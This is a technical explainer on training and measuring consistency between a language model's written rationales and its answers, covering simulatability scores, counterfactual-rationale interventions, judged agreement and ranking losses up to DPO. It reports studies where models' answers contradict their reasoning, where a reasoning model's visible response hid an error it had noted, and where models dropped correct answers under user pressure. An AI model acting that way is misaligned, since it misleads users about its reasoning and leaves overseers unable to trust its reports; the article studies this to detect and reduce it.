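# Ranking Losses for Consistency Between a Language Model's Rationales and Its Answers

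## Rationales, answers and the ways they disagree

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a user asks it a question, it often writes an explanation along with its answer. This explanation has several names, including chain of thought, reasoning trace and rationale. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines rationales as free-text reasoning steps that people or language models produce while solving a problem. The answer is the model's final output: a label, an option, a number or a rating. Readers use the rationale to judge whether to trust the answer, which only works if the rationale supports that answer. It usually does, but a model can write an explanation that supports one conclusion and then output another.

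Ranking losses are one way to train this mismatch out of a model. A loss is a number that training reduces, and a ranking loss falls when one score rises above another. The two scores might be the probabilities of the same answer after a rationale that supports it and after one that does not.

### Writing a rationale, then an answer

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" from StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a rationale that says, roughly, that Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea, Vulcan is the Roman god of fire and the forge, and the two stand for different things in different mythologies, which leads to "no". A rationale that leads to "yes" is just as easy to write, such as this invented one: Poseidon and Vulcan both belong to the ruling family of gods, both command a destructive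 force of nature, and both had temples and festivals, so they are similar. A rationale that supports a different answer to the same question is called a counterfactual rationale and, as this example shows, it need not contain an outright falsehood.

A model writes both the rationale and the answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The rationale usually comes first, so when the model reaches the answer, its input is the question plus everything it has written so far. It then assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" the same way it did to every earlier token.

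Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, which is tiny for anything longer than a sentence. Sixty tokens at 0.8 each come to about 0.0000015. Researchers therefore work with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these numbers, which add where probabilities multiply. A log-probability is zero for a certainty and falls as the text becomes less likely: 0.9 becomes −0.11, 0.1 becomes −2.30, and the sixty tokens come to −13.4. For a question x, a rationale r and an answer a:

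log P(r, a | x) = log P(r | x) + log P(a | x, r)

Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to teach a model from examples, raises this sum. Zhu and colleagues describe it as joining the rationale and answer into a single string and maximising that string's probability. In the second term, the model predicts the answer with the rationale among its inputs, so it can use the rationale, but the formula doesn't measure whether it does.

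Suppose one model uses the rationale about the sea and the forge and assigns "no" a probability of 0.95. Another uses only the question and assigns the same probability. Both incur the same loss on the answer, about 0.05. Their predictions would differ only if someone swapped in the "yes" rationale, which would lower the first model's probability for "no" but leave the second's unchanged. Ordinary training data contain no such swaps. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the rationales for their training sets and kept only those that led to the correct answer. This is sensible quality control, but it also removes every example that could distinguish the two models. Long rationales add to the problem by reducing the answer's share of the loss. With a sixty-token rationale and a one-token answer, the answer supplies only one of sixty-one terms.

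A model can still use its rationale where the rationale helps. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on four sets of mathematics problems, which would be hard to explain if the answers didn't depend on the rationales. But accuracy fell on 11 of their 18 tasks. How strongly training pushes a model to use its rationale seems to depend on how hard the answer is to get without it.

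Research on this problem often uses one of two set-ups. In the first, a single model writes both the rationale and the answer. In the second, a pipeline, one model (the writer) produces the rationale, and another (the reader) produces the answer from the question and the rationale. Paul and colleagues built a pipeline and trained each half separately. A pipeline makes it easy to give the reader a different rationale and see whether its answer changes. However, the reader may still not depend on the rationale, because it also sees the question.

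### The shortcut

The question can therefore influence the answer directly or through the rationale. When a model learns to rely on the direct path, Paul and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut between the question and the correct answer. Such a model may still write an excellent rationale, but its answer would have been the same without it.

They looked for the shortcut by giving models counterfactual rationales, and found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time. Which model followed the rationale varied by question. Given a rationale claiming that members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA, GPT-4 still answered "false", while Meta's LLaMA-3-70B switched to "true". When the question was whether an albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest, GPT-4 followed the counterfactual rationale and LLaMA-3-70B did not.

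Ignoring a false rationale is the right thing for a model to do if the goal is accuracy. Paul and colleagues noticed that on mathematics problems GPT-4 treated the altered steps as mistakes and then generated correct ones. But the swap tests whether the answer depends on the rationale, and if it doesn't, readers can learn little from the rationale about where the answer came from.

Evidence from unaltered rationales supports the same conclusion. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined about 168,000 steps where the written reasoning did not match a proxy for the model's commitment to an answer. In the most common pattern, the model had already committed to an answer but kept writing plausible steps. Replacing those steps left accuracy essentially unchanged (a difference of −0.002). Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more, so the answers depended on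 only some parts of the rationale.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a stranger case, from a task in which models count the items in a list. One frontier model abandoned its tally at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to verify the number, and then answered 198, which was correct. This is unlikely to be luck, so the model presumably arrived at 198 by some means other than the written tally.

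### Correctness, consistency, plausibility, faithfulness

The 198 was correct, and the rationale did not support it. Several properties are in play here, and they come apart.

An answer is correct if it matches the accepted one, and consistent with the model's rationale if it is the answer the rationale supports. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale looks to a reader. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, though definitions of faithfulness vary. Paul and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's idea that a faithful explanation accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, but their own working definition is how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to arrive at a correct answer, which mixes in correctness. They also concede that their causal analysis does not evaluate the model's real internal reasoning.

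*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of plausibility without faithfulness in reasoning models, which write a long passage of working before the visible response. In one case, the model noted in its working that its result was not among the options and attributed this to a typo or a miscalculation. Its visible response then presented option A as the correct answer based on the information provided, so someone who saw only the response would not notice the problem.

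Model responses can be sorted into four groups by correctness and consistency. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beg to Differ*, using multiple-choice questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages. The table below illustrates each group with the Poseidon example, where the correct answer is "no". The shares in the last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and mismatch rates they report for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

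| | Rationale supports | Answer | Share in English | Share in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and consistent | no | no | 86.0% | 72.7% |
| Correct but inconsistent | yes | no | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Wrong but consistent | yes | yes | 11.9% | 17.5% |
| Wrong and inconsistent | no | yes | 1.2% | 4.1% |

Answers can be right or wrong whether or not the rationale supports them, but correctness and support are not statistically independent. In English, the rationale failed to support 8.9% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, compared with 1.2% of its right ones. Most wrong answers still had a supporting rationale, so a check for consistency alone would pass them.

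These shares are rough estimates. Ovalle and colleagues count a rationale as unsupportive whether it points to another option or is merely inconclusive. Another language model judged the rationales, and it chose the same option as the human annotators in 62.5% of a validation set of only 24 cases. It also read the Korean responses in English translation, which may account for some of the higher share in Korean.

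Faithfulness is not in the table because no one can judge it from a single response. The top row would look the same whether the model reasoned from the sea and the forge to "no" or took the shortcut.

### Two cases of mismatch

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to answer questions from a set of retrieved documents and to refuse when the documents did not contain the answer. One question asked who has scored the most goals in world football. In its rationale, the model compared the candidates, concluded that the answer was Josef Bican, with 805 goals, and named two sources. In its response, it then apologised and said that the search results did not contain an answer.

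The training rewarded correct answers, good citations, proper format and appropriate refusals. None of these rewards depended on whether the rationale supported the decision to answer or refuse, and Sim and colleagues suspect that this omission causes the mismatches. A model can learn when refusing earns a reward without learning to write reasoning that justifies the refusal. They describe the mismatches as occasional, and added a reward for reasoning that entails the decision.

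Social pressure produces the same split. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer over eight more rounds without offering new evidence. In one example, the question was about the location of tonsillar tissue and the correct option was C. After a single "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the options again, concluded in its rationale that the answer was C, and output D. On two multiple-choice datasets, when the model first abandoned a correct answer, its rationale still reached the correct one about half the time.

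Li and colleagues also looked at the probabilities at the point where the rationale ends and the answer letter should come next. In 84% of the cases with a right rationale and a wrong answer, the correct letter was the most probable one there, and its average probability was 0.82. The full response still ended on a different letter. A training method that scores agreement by that single probability would therefore miss the disagreement in most of these cases.

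### Changing the answer or changing the rationale

Training can repair a mismatch in two ways. If a model writes the "yes" rationale about Poseidon and Vulcan and then answers "no", training can either change the answer to "yes" or keep the "no" and change the rationale to one about the sea and the forge.

Making the answer follow the rationale gives the rationale real influence over the answer, which faithfulness requires. It also improves accuracy when the rationale was right, as in the Bican and tonsils examples, but it makes a correct response wrong when only the answer was right, as in the Poseidon example. If every inconsistent answer from Qwen3-32B in Korean switched to whatever its rationale supported, at most 4.1% of responses could go from wrong to right, and up to 5.7% could go from right to wrong. In English the two figures are nearly equal.

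Li and colleagues tried something close to this by having the model regenerate its answer to match the rationale whenever the two disagreed. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on one multiple-choice dataset and 1.7 on the other. By their account, a rationale written under pressure also contained the wrong option that the user had been pushing, and the regenerated answer often chose that option. The result shows that a rationale can reach the right conclusion and still be a poor source for the answer, but they did not retrain the model, so it is only weak evidence of what training could achieve.

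Fitting the rationale to the answer does not change accuracy, because the answer stays the same. The model may only become better at justifying whatever it was going to output. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) shows that an answer only loosely constrains its rationale. The method starts from a student's wrong answer to a mathematics problem and has a model generate several lines of reasoning that could have led to it. To check each one, the method hides the final answer and has a model continue the flawed logic without correcting it, to see whether it reaches the same wrong answer. Several rationales can pass this check for a single answer, though the student presumably followed at most one of them.

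In a pipeline, the designer can fix a disagreement by training the reader, which changes the answers, or the writer, which changes the rationales. A single model produces both texts with the same weights, so a loss that measures only agreement can fall whether the answer or the rationale changes.

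## How disagreement between a rationale and an answer is measured

To measure disagreement between a rationale and an answer, researchers test whether the rationale helps a second model predict the answer, replace the rationale to see whether the answer changes, or ask a reader which answer the rationale supports. A response can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Predicting the answer

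A simulator is a second model, or a person, that tries to predict the first model's answer. If a rationale is informative, the simulator should predict better with it than without it. The simplest score is the simulator's accuracy given both the question and the rationale. But Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that this accuracy can be high even when the rationale explains nothing. The simulator may guess the answer from the question alone, or the rationale may state the answer, a problem they call label leakage.

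Their corrected score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), needs three predictions for each example: one from the question and rationale together, one from the question alone and one from the rationale alone. A prediction is right if it matches the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. An example counts as leaking if the simulator is right from the rationale alone. The score is then:

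gain = (1 if right with question and rationale, otherwise 0) − (1 if right with question alone, otherwise 0)

LAS = ½ × (mean gain over leaking examples + mean gain over non-leaking examples)

One question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. A model's rationale was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. The simulator predicted the answer "exhaustion" only when given this rationale, so the example has a gain of 1 and belongs to the leaking group. Another question asks when people buy more products. The answer was "economic boom", but the human-written rationale only repeated a different option, "being able to use". The simulator predicted the answer correctly without the rationale but not with it, so this example has a gain of −1 and belongs to the non-leaking group.

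A made-up example shows why the grouping matters. Suppose 900 of 1,000 rationales state the answer. The simulator correctly predicts 720 of those answers from the question alone and all 900 with the rationale, a gain of 20 points. For the other 100, it correctly predicts 60 from the question alone and 40 with the rationale, a loss of 20 points. LAS is therefore zero, even though rationales raise the simulator's overall accuracy from 78% to 94%.

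Hase and colleagues found something similar on CommonsenseQA. The simulator was 92.3% accurate with rationales from a model that answered first and then wrote a rationale, and 90.1% accurate with human-written ones. But the model's rationales had an LAS of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human rationales.

Leakage is not itself a fault. Hase and colleagues estimate that human rationales leak about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% on SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. But because LAS weights leaking and nonleaking rationales equally, the 3% of SNLI examples whose rationales don't leak determine half of the score for human rationales. The scores are also noisy. The −1.3 became 0.3 and 6.3 when the researchers retrained the models from other random starting points, and using a different simulator changed the human score on SNLI from 4.3 to −1.1.

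To check the simulator model, three of the researchers took its role on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the model's (0.53), but their gains from the rationales correlated less well (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of the rationales did not correlate with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was that the rationale gave away the answer, so asking people which rationales they like would reward leakage, which LAS controls for.

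Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, and Paul and colleagues both use the name LAS for a measure without the correction, the simulator's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it. In the invented example, this gives 16 instead of 0. The difference matters for chains of thought because they tend to end by stating their conclusion. One rationale in *SCOTT*, for example, ends "Thus, someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries." If training makes a model state its conclusions more clearly, this version of LAS can rise even if the reasoning is no more informative.

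Simulators have also become much more capable since 2020 and can often do the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models explanations of a text classifier's past decisions and had them predict its decisions on new texts. The classifier had mislabelled half of the new texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations of any kind, including rationales, added little. In one case, a method that described the class "dentist" with words like "Professor" and "Faculty" did exactly as well as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth".

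Hiding the class names stops simulators from solving the task directly, but it brings back leakage. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels like "Class_1", the best explanations merely named the class. Simulators did gain from explanations in some cases, most clearly on emotion labels that are hard to tell apart, where their own guesses were worse.

The simulator can instead predict the model's answer to a different question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses related questions, so that an explanation that repeats the original answer should reveal less about the answer to be predicted, and finds that explanations helped to predict the behaviour of every model it evaluated. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar set-up with both people and language models, and tells participants to predict the model's answer instead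 of giving their own, though it is hard to know whether they comply. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) warns that people may rely on their knowledge of the world. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told language models to simulate the classifier, scores generally fell.

### Replacing the rationale

A more direct test is to change the rationale and see what happens to the answer. Paul and colleagues borrow their definitions from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the influence that passes through an intermediate variable from the influence that bypasses it. Here the intermediate variable is the rationale. They start with a question X₀ and its rationale R₀, then alter the question to get X₁ and its rationale R₁. Writing Y₀₁ for the model's output given question X₀ and rationale R₁, and so on:

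indirect effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁]

direct effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀]

E is the average over examples. The indirect effect is measured by replacing the rationale while keeping the question, and the direct effect by replacing the question while keeping the rationale. In practice, Paul and colleagues compute both as differences in accuracy, in percentage points.

In the Poseidon example, the altered question replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and the new rationale explains that Poseidon and Neptune are both sea gods with similar roles. Measuring the indirect effect means keeping the original question about Vulcan but supplying the Neptune rationale. A model that switches from "no" to "yes" has followed the rationale. For the direct effect, the question is about Neptune and the rationale is the one for Vulcan.

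They first tested two large models on rationales that each model had written itself, using StrategyQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA: accuracy | 69.2 | 93.5 |
| StrategyQA: indirect effect | 15.3 | 40.0 |
| StrategyQA: direct effect | 9.1 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K: accuracy | 70.1 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K: indirect effect | 56.3 | 21.01 |
| GSM8K: direct effect | 1.01 | 30.01 |

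If the accuracies in the table are the starting points for the effects, replacing the rationale lowered GPT-4's accuracy on StrategyQA much more than ChatGPT's mainly because GPT-4 started higher. Both models would have ended at about 54%, close to chance on yes/no questions. A drop in accuracy can't exceed the accuracy a model started with, so it's risky to use this score to compare how much a strong model and a weak one depend on their rationales.

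On GSM8K, the same subtraction gives about 14% for ChatGPT and about 60% for GPT-4. Paul and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low indirect effect to its tendency to correct the altered steps. A model can therefore score low either because it ignores its rationale or because it detects the mistake in it.

High scores are ambiguous too. Paul and colleagues noticed that rationales for multiple-choice questions often contain the answer, and that a model they had fine-tuned on such rationales learned to copy it. Such a model would score high because its answer would change with every new rationale, even though it used none of the steps.

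They then ran the test on twelve models, using rationales from GPT-4, which was not one of the twelve. The models are now old, so the results are mostly of historical interest. Indirect effects ranged from 2.6 (ChatGPT) to 36.9 (Flan-T5-11B) on StrategyQA, and from 1.4 (LLaMA-2-7B-Chat) to 62.6 (GPT-3.5-Instruct) on GSM8K. On a third task, about cause and effect, no effect exceeded 8.5, probably because the smaller models were close to guessing.

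Paul and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, may discourage faithful reasoning. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's results on GSM8K fit this suggestion well, with a direct effect of 36.7 and an indirect effect of 1.4. ChatGPT's results on GSM8K do not fit it, with a direct effect of 16.6 and an indirect effect of 57.8. The indirect effect also varied with which model wrote the rationale. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was 15.3 with its own rationales and 2.6 with GPT-4's.

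In a cruder test, Wang and colleagues replaced half of the rationale's tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. For a small model that had learned from human-written rationales, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.1%, so the model barely needed the rationale. Because random tokens don't point to another answer, this test can show that a model needs an intact rationale, but not that it would follow a different one.

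### Flawed reasoning inside a reasoning model

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) apply the intervention to large reasoning models. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Han and colleagues place this text at the start of the tested model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compare the result with what it writes without the inserted text.

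They call the answer that a piece of text supports its stance. A response is stance-consistent if its working, its explanation (if it has one) and its final answer all have the same stance, or if a later part identifies what was wrong in an earlier one. The inserted reasoning has causal influence if it changes the stance of the model's new working or of its final answer. For an original response o and a response o′ after the insertion:

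faithful = 1 if o is consistent, o′ is consistent and the insertion had causal influence; otherwise 0

They only count cases where the inserted reasoning opposes the model's original stance, since otherwise "no change" would mean nothing.

The definition has some odd consequences. Suppose a model originally solves a problem with consistent working and the answer 12, and the inserted reasoning contains a mistake that leads to 15.

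| New working | Final answer | Consistent | Causal influence | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues to 15 | 15 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reaches 12 without mentioning the slip | 12 | no | no | no |
| Points out the slip and reaches 12 | 12 | yes | no | no |
| Continues to 15 | 12, without comment | no | yes | no |

The only response in the table that counts as faithful is wrong. Han and colleagues intend this, because they want to separate faithfulness from accuracy. The third row is harder to defend. The model found and explained the error in the inserted reasoning, but its response counts as unfaithful because it returned to its original answer. The combined score therefore does not fully solve the problem that GPT-4 posed for the indirect effect, although its components distinguish corrections the model explains from those it makes silently.

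Across twelve open models, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. The main reason was inconsistency after the insertion, followed by a lack of causal influence, so open corrections probably don't account for most of the failures. Faithfulness ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Larger size helped in the Qwen3 family, where the 8B model scored 42.0%, but not in OpenAI's gpt-oss family, where the 20B model scored 32.1% and the 120B model 27.5%.

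Code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) had the lowest scores, and legal decisions had the highest (70.2%). Han and colleagues attribute the gap to silent corrections, because a mathematics problem has one right answer that the model has to get back to, while a legal question often allows a defensible argument for the new position. After controlling for model and task, they found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness.

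In a comparison of the same models at different stages of training, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B. The comparison covers only two model families, but the drops are large, and the rewards in this kind of training mostly depend on format and correct final answers.

The method requires editing the model's reasoning, which developers of closed models often prevent outsiders from doing. When Han and colleagues instead supplied the flawed reasoning in a conversation, the models often treated it as something the user had written. Their main results therefore cover only open models.

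### Reading the rationale

To decide what stance a piece of text has, Han and colleagues had o3 read it. This is the third kind of test, judged agreement, and a reader can apply it to any response without running the original model again. If J(x, r) is the answer that the reader thinks rationale r supports for question x, and a is the model's answer, then:

agreement = share of examples where J(x, r) = a

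This measurement takes little enough compute that some reinforcement-learning methods use it as a reward, but its accuracy depends on the model that reads the rationales. Han and colleagues compared o3's decisions with those of eight graduate students on 1,035 items and found close agreement on stances (an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The judge that Ovalle and colleagues used for multilingual rationales agreed with people much less often.

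It isn't always obvious which answer a rationale supports. In one example from *SCOTT*, a language model had to justify answering "no" to whether Sam Harris worships Shiva. It called Harris a Hindu and Shiva a Hindu god, then concluded that he does not worship Shiva. A reader could take this rationale to support "no" because of its conclusion, or "yes" because of its premises. When Wang and colleagues had three people judge rationales on their grammar, new information and support for the answer, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

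*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for metrics that measure how well a rationale agrees with an answer. It starts from a rationale that contains only the model's answer, since no other text could agree with the answer more. A good metric should give this rationale its highest score. The score should stay steady when the rationale is reworded and change when its meaning changes. It should also be about the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

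The four metrics tested all subtract a simulator's accuracy without the rationale from its accuracy with it. The results below are for e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations.

| Simulator | Score for the bare answer (higher is better) | Shift when the meaning changes (higher is better) | Gap between right and wrong answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −7.3 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
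| Pretrained, then trained on correct answers | −1.7 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Pretrained, then trained on the model's answers | 9.1 | 5.2 | 33.0 |
| Not pretrained, trained on the model's answers | 54.8 | 40.8 | 1.9 |

Two of the metrics gave the perfectly consistent rationale a negative score. The third simulator resembles the one Hase and colleagues used, and its score depended heavily on whether the model was right. Chan and colleagues attribute these problems to pretraining, which makes it hard to separate the rationale's contribution from what the simulator learned in pretraining. Their alternative, a simulator without pretraining, did best on this dataset but not on every dataset. On two versions of CommonsenseQA, changing the rationale's meaning moved the alternative's score by about 26 points, compared with more than 80 for the simulator trained on correct answers. No metric met all three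 requirements on every dataset.

Chan and colleagues require the highest possible score for a rationale that only states the answer, because they want to measure agreement. Hase and colleagues want to measure information beyond the answer, so LAS puts such a rationale in the leaking group, where it can't dominate the result. Both choices are reasonable. A model could reach perfect agreement by replacing every rationale with its answer, so a training method that only rewards agreement needs another incentive to keep the reasoning.

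### Evidence about faithfulness

A good simulation score can't show that the rationale produced the answer. On SNLI, the model that answered first and explained afterwards had a LAS of 4.3, the same as human rationales, although its explanations could not have affected its answers. Such an explanation may still accurately describe what caused the answer, but the score does not establish that. A bad score is also hard to interpret, because the simulator may be poor at using explanations.

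Finding that a rationale and an answer disagree is more informative than finding that they agree. If a rationale clearly supports B and the model answers A, the rationale as written can't be the whole account of the answer. But when the rationale also supports A, the model may still have reached A by a shortcut from the question rather than through the rationale. Chan and colleagues make the same point about their ideal rationale, which agrees perfectly with the answer but reveals almost nothing about how the model reached it.

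Interventions come closest to measuring faithfulness, since they test how changing the rationale affects the answer. They can show that an answer depends on the rationale's text, but a model that merely copies the last line would show the same dependence. They also use text that someone else wrote or altered, which a model may treat differently from its own. Han and colleagues describe their measure as a behavioural proxy because a model's text need not correspond to its computation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* reports a stronger claim by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that existing tests of faithfulness measure only consistency.

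## How a ranking loss works and what it can compare

Replacing a rationale and checking whether the answer changes shows whether the answer depends on the rationale, and the same comparison can also be used to train the model. In the earlier question about Poseidon and Vulcan, suppose the answer "no" has a log-probability of −0.3 after the rationale about the sea and the forge, which supports it, and −0.5 after the counterfactual rationale. (All numbers for this example are invented.) These are probabilities of 0.74 and 0.61, so the model answers "no" either way and the rationale has little effect.

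A ranking loss takes two scores like these, s₁ for the one that should be higher and s₂ for the other. The loss falls as the gap s₁ − s₂ grows. Here the gap is 0.2.

### The hinge loss and the logistic loss

The hinge loss is zero when s₁ exceeds s₂ by at least a margin m. Otherwise, it equals the shortfall, m − (s₁ − s₂).

hinge loss = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

With a margin of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the loss is 0.8. While the gap is below the margin, the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each score) is −1 for s₁ and +1 for s₂. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes s₁ up and s₂ down, with the same strength however far the gap is below the margin. Once the gap exceeds the margin, both gradients are zero and the pair has no further effect.

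Paul and colleagues use this loss with a margin of 1, but their printed formula adds the gap to the margin instead of subtracting it. Minimizing that formula would shrink the gap, and their stated aim is to widen it, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

The logistic loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two items. It gives the probability that item 1 beats item 2 as

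e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right order:

logistic loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂) = log(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

The derivative of the loss is −σ(s₂ − s₁) with respect to s₁ and +σ(s₂ − s₁) with respect to s₂. Both have a magnitude equal to the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the wrong order. This probability is close to 1 when the scores are badly reversed and shrinks as s₁ − s₂ grows.

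| Gap | Hinge loss (margin 1) | Size of hinge gradient | Logistic loss | Size of logistic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The main practical difference, shown in the last two rows, is that the hinge loss stops widening the gap between a pair's scores once it is large enough, while the logistic loss keeps widening it. A log-probability has no lower limit, so s₂ can keep falling and the logistic loss never reaches zero.

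### Why the right answer can become less likely

Both losses depend only on the gap s₁ − s₂, so adding the same constant to both scores changes neither loss. Two very different models can therefore have the same ranking loss. In the table below, probabilities are in brackets, and the last column is the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of "no" after the supporting rationale.

| | "No" after the supporting rationale | "No" after the counterfactual one | Gap | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Cross-entropy |
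|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.3 (0.74) | −0.5 (0.61) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| Intended result | −0.1 (0.90) | −1.6 (0.20) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Same gap, shifted down by 1.9 | −2.0 (0.14) | −3.5 (0.03) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the ranking is as good as intended, but the model would now probably answer "yes" even after the rationale that supports "no". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that shifting every response's score by any amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the predicted preferences.

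It may seem odd that training could reach the last row, since the gradient for s₁ always pushes it up. But training changes the model's weights, and both scores depend on the same weights. The two inputs share a question and an answer, so a change that makes "no" less likely after the counterfactual rationale can easily make it less likely after the supporting one too. For a small training step of size η,

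change in s₁ ≈ η w (‖∇s₁‖² − ∇s₁·∇s₂)

where ∇s₁ and ∇s₂ are the gradients of the two scores with respect to the weights, and w is the size of the loss gradient from the first table. The preferred score falls whenever ∇s₁·∇s₂ is larger than ‖∇s₁‖², which can happen when the two inputs affect the weights in similar ways.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that it can occur even with a single prompt and one-token responses. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. At the worst point in training, the probability of "No" had dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Some displacement is harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03,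 but much of it went to variants such as lower-case "yes". *DPO-Shift* (2025) also finds the effect on test data.

The usual remedy is to add a cross-entropy term, which is the loss from supervised fine-tuning:

total loss = −log P("no" | question, supporting rationale) + λ × ranking loss

With the hinge loss and a weight λ of 1, the three rows of the table have total losses of 1.1, 0.1 and 2.0, so the shifted model has a higher loss than the untrained one. The extra term adds η‖∇s₁‖² to the change in s₁, but a large λ or a large overlap between the gradients can outweigh this, so the right answer is not guaranteed to become more likely.

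### More than two candidates

A question can have several candidate rationales, and there are several ways to rank more than two of them. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to a whole ordering. It treats the ordering as a series of choices: first the best of all K candidates, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the scores are numbered from best to worst, then

P(ordering) = product over k = 1, …, K of e^s_k / (e^s_k + e^s_(k+1) + … + e^s_K)

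and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With two candidates it reduces to the logistic loss. Suppose that a third rationale about Poseidon is irrelevant to the question, and that "no" has a log-probability of −0.4 after it. The desired order is supporting, irrelevant, counterfactual. The first choice has a probability of 0.37 and the second 0.52, so the whole ordering has a probability of about 0.19 and the loss is about 1.65. Guessing among the six possible orders would give 1.79, so this model is barely better than chance.

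Often a designer knows which rationales are good and which are bad but has no order within each group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, use a loss for this case in a method they call alignment fine-tuning:

group loss = log(1 + sum over all good-bad pairs of e^(s_bad − s_good))

This loss is also the logistic loss when there is one good rationale and one bad one. It pushes every good rationale above every bad one but does not rank the good ones against each other.

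Breaking a full ordering into pairs takes much more computation as the list grows, because five candidates make ten pairs and ten candidates make forty-five. In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) compared pairwise and listwise losses for models that score explanations. They report that listwise losses work best when quality levels are clearly separated, and that pairwise losses are more robust to noisy annotations. The second result seems plausible, since one misplaced candidate affects several of the choices in a Plackett-Luce ordering.

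### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is a logistic ranking loss with a particular score. It compares two responses to the same prompt, such as two rationales for one question. The score of a response y to a prompt x is

s(y) = β log(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x))

P is the probability under the model in training, and P_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before the preference training. The constant β sets the scale. Writing y₁ for the preferred response and y₂ for the other,

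DPO loss = −log σ(β log(P(y₁ | x) / P_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(P(y₂ | x) / P_ref(y₂ | x)))

The form comes from reinforcement learning. There, the goal is to maximise a reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The best possible model for a reward function R has

P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

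R(x, y) = β log(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

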